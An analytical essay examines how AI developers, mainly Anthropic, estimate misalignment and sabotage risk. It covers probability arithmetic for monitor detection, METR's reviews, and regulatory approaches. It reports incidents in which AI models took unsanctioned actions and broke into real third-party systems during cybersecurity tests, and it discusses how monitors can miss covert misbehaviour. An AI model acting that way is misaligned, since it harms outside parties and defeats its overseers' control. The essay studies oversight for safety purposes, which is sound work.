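|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
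| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, together with harm (Claim 4) | Included on the left | Low (Claim 5) |

Every entry in the table is a word rather than a number, so nobody can multiply them. Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough, essentially because Anthropic tried hard to think of others. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because it would be difficult to do unnoticed and few people would want to.

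Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports most of the others. Covert capabilities are the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If models lack them, not having seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Finding no such misalignment lowers that probability to about 1% if it would be detected 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would be detected 20% of the time.

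The same assumption, that misaligned models show detectable signs, also affects how the evidence combines. Claim 3 rests on four arguments: earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to be severely misaligned, models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so conspicuously, the training processes seem unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment, and the pre-release tests found none. Anthropic rates the conclusion of each argument as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" and the combined conclusion as "very unlikely". If the probability of severe misalignment started at 50% and each argument alone would reduce it to 20%, four independent arguments would reduce it to 0.4%. But if all four depend on this assumption, together they could be worth little more than one, and the probability would stay near 20%.

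Claim 5 comes closest to the arithmetic of monitoring when it discusses harm that Anthropic could still reverse. It argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then act. Suppose monitors cover half of the places where a model might misbehave and catch 30% of the attempts there. Each attempt then has a 15% chance of detection, and 20 independent attempts have a 96% chance of at least one detection. If the reason monitors miss one attempt applies to all of them, the chance stays at 15%. If the first attempt does irreversible damage, the chance of detecting the model beforehand is also 15%. Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately and judges them likely to be mitigated too.

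The words in the table rest on three kinds of evidence. Evaluations of the automated monitoring could supply measured miss rates, which are rate claims about the safeguards. Much of this monitoring examines records only after the agent has acted, so it cannot prevent the first irreversible action. Other safeguards act on single decisions: sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, classifiers block some of its actions, and people review proposed code changes. Everything else is expert judgement, including the list of pathways and the overall rating. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude may share the blind spots of the models under review because it belongs to the same family.

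### From very low to low

Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models has risen in the past year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from a preview of Mythos very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its mitigation work to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to "low", according to Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

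The immediate cause of the new rating was a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it said the rating reflected greater uncertainty after these incidents were disclosed. A rating can therefore rise even if nobody has observed a higher failure rate, because doubt about the evidence is part of the risk, as in Strigini's example of the analyst who is 90% sure.

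A rate is available for one incident, which occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%.

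This failure rate is high, but it applies to a narrow set of cases. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general releases were off. The figure shows that overstepping instructions is not always rare when a capable model has a hard goal and access to the outside world, but it does not estimate how often Mythos 5 does so in ordinary use. Anthropic had not yet reviewed these transcripts when it published its August report.

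In other tests, Claude models broke into real third-party systems. An evaluation partner had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for such cases. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

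The failure rate again depends on the reference class. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one per 120 million, while the three incidents in the first scan give one per 47,000. Neither rate is useful, because the 481 million transcripts are mostly work in which a break-in could hardly have happened, and the first scan left out relevant cases.

Finding the four known incidents is also weak evidence that the wider search works well. If the search missed half of all such incidents, it would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result cannot rule out a 50% miss rate at 95% confidence. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

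A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, drew attention to the delay in detecting the incidents. By the company's account at that time, the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concludes that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case strengthens that criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

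People also disagreed about what the incidents were evidence of. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who follows AI companies' conduct. Anthropic had told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. If the misconfiguration explains the break-ins, the fix is to configure tests properly, and the incidents hardly affect the estimate of misalignment. If the break-ins are evidence of misaligned goals, they belong in the "known" row of Anthropic's table. Counting failures cannot settle this, because someone must first decide what the failures have in common.

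Safeguards on single decisions also failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block dangerous biological content did not run on contractors' platforms for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report and downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. If a filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 95% of traffic, about 6% of dangerous requests get through, assuming they are equally common everywhere. About 84% of those never went through the filter, so testing it more thoroughly would not reveal the problem.

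### METR's agreement, and its reason

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August argument. It was written for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

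The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second doubt is more serious, because if Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the rating provides no information about the risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

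METR relies on the second factor in the formula. A misaligned model with weak safeguards might still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, reasoning that a model would have to get too many things right. The argument is sensible, but it weakens as models become more capable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Safeguards that were adequate only because the model was limited may then be inadequate.

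Measuring the limits of a model's capabilities is also becoming difficult. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on observed weaknesses, such as a tendency to misread subtle instructions and to focus on the wrong measures of success. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Observed weaknesses are some evidence that a model is limited, but they do not show how much better it could perform with a better prompt or better tools.

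Limited capability has supported METR's conclusions since the first of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR (2026) based part of its confidence about Claude Opus 4.6 on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Such failure-free operation is the same kind of evidence as a clean test run. It is some evidence against failures that people would notice, but very little evidence that a model isn't doing safety research slightly worse than it could.

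METR has also criticised the measurements behind another part of Anthropic's case, which concerns the risk that AI will speed up research too fast for people to control. The February argument relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR (2026) agreed with the February conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

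The disagreement had grown by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to trigger extra precautions before the danger arrives, but it is hard to use that way if two sets of experts with access to private data cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it.

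The terms of access affect how much an outsider can learn from these reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR saw far more for the November work, but it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. As a result, readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot repeat its reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

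Reviewers have also begun to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Common standards of evidence across developers would help, because a word such as "low" could now mean quite different probabilities at different companies.

### Putting a number on a safety case

A developer could try to replace the words with probabilities. Suppose it claims that the chance of its agent causing a catastrophe in a year is less than 1 in 20,000. The claim could break down into three:

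| Sub-claim | Probability | Evidence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts something seriously harmful during the year | At most 1 in 20 | 59 comparable years without an attempt |
| The safeguards miss the attempt | At most 1 in 50 | 149 realistic attempts, all caught |
| An attempt that gets through causes a catastrophe | At most 1 in 20 | 59 uncaught attempts without a catastrophe |

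The three probabilities multiply to 1 in 20,000. Only the second is easy to test, because testers can stage attempts, although staged attempts may not resemble real ones. Estimating the first requires decades of experience, but models last only months. Simulated deployments could add cases, but only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would in use. Evidence for the third has to come from expert judgement about what the agent could do, because nobody would want to collect it by experiment.

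Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if each one assumes the earlier events have happened. The attempts that matter most come from agents skilful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards may do worse against them than against the average staged attempt. If the safeguards miss half of these attempts instead of 1 in 50, the total rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 800.

Doubt about the sub-claims adds up as well. If assessors are 95% sure of each one, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. If a wrong sub-claim meant a 1% risk of catastrophe, that doubt alone would contribute a risk of 0.15%, or about 1 in 670, thirty times the headline figure.

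In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined whether anyone can calculate such confidence for a real argument. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method that makes assessors record possible objections to each step, to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They found that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it can improve the safety case. To make the judgements easier to reproduce, they proposed having several language models estimate the probability of each basic claim, compare their reasons and revise their answers, as human experts do in a Delphi study. This could make the estimates more consistent, but it would not make them calibrated, because nobody has a set of past catastrophes and near-catastrophes from frontier models to check them against, and language models trained on similar text may share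 the same errors.

### A failure probability set by a regulator

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and that a statistical test certify whether a system meets it. This would separate the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the decision about whether the system is below that level. Anthropic's report leaves both decisions with the developer.

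The test relies on the system's scores following a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they do, fewer tests can support a low estimate of the failure rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system fails whenever its score exceeds 0.5. In 1,000 random tests, the scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and none exceeds 0.5. The limit is four standard deviations above the average, and a score from a normal distribution exceeds that point about once in 32,000 times. The rule of three, which doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 from the same tests.

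The assumption makes the claim about a hundred times stronger, and no observed failures support that increase. If the scores had the same average and spread but slightly fatter tails (a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, for instance), the failure rate would be about 1 in 560, and the system would still have a 17% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Testers can check whether the scores look normal, but 1,000 scores contain very little information about the tail, where the failures are. Jones and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted a normal distribution to the riskiness of queries.

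The assumption is more believable for a system with a steady numerical output than for a language model, which may refuse nearly every wording of a request but comply fully with one.

The proposal also excludes attacks, which would be hard to include in any test based on random inputs because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Even an unskilled attacker who tried 32,000 random inputs would have a 63% chance of triggering a failure that occurs, on average, once in 32,000 inputs. For accidents in ordinary use, a certificate of this kind could still be valuable, provided the regulator also specifies the inputs, the unit of use and what counts as a failure.

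### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not say what probability is acceptable. It comes closest for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, where it requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance to suit the system's purpose. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The Act therefore calls for a claim about rates but lets the provider decide what rate is acceptable.

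The Act also has rules for individual decisions by high-risk systems. The systems must keep logs, people must be able to override or stop them, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can in many cases demand an explanation of the system's role in it. An operator can meet all these requirements without estimating the probability that a particular decision is wrong.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk, to evaluate the models, test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Developers who sign it define risk tiers, mainly by a model's capabilities, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. They may include numerical estimates of risk, but the code does not set a maximum failure rate or require a risk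 score for each output. Capability tiers fit the way METR reasons about Anthropic's models and share its weakness, because a developer that cannot find the upper limit of a model's capabilities cannot be sure which tier the model belongs in.

Companies can change their own policies more quickly than laws can change. Anthropic writes its risk reports under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz relays the criticism that this version dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a worse rating informs the company's next decision but does not determine it.

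In the United States, the White House announced on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The announced measures cover who checks a company and how it controls its own work. They do not include a failure rate or require evidence about individual decisions, though the standards could add either. Until the standards appear, the auditors will have to start work without a common definition of adequate control.
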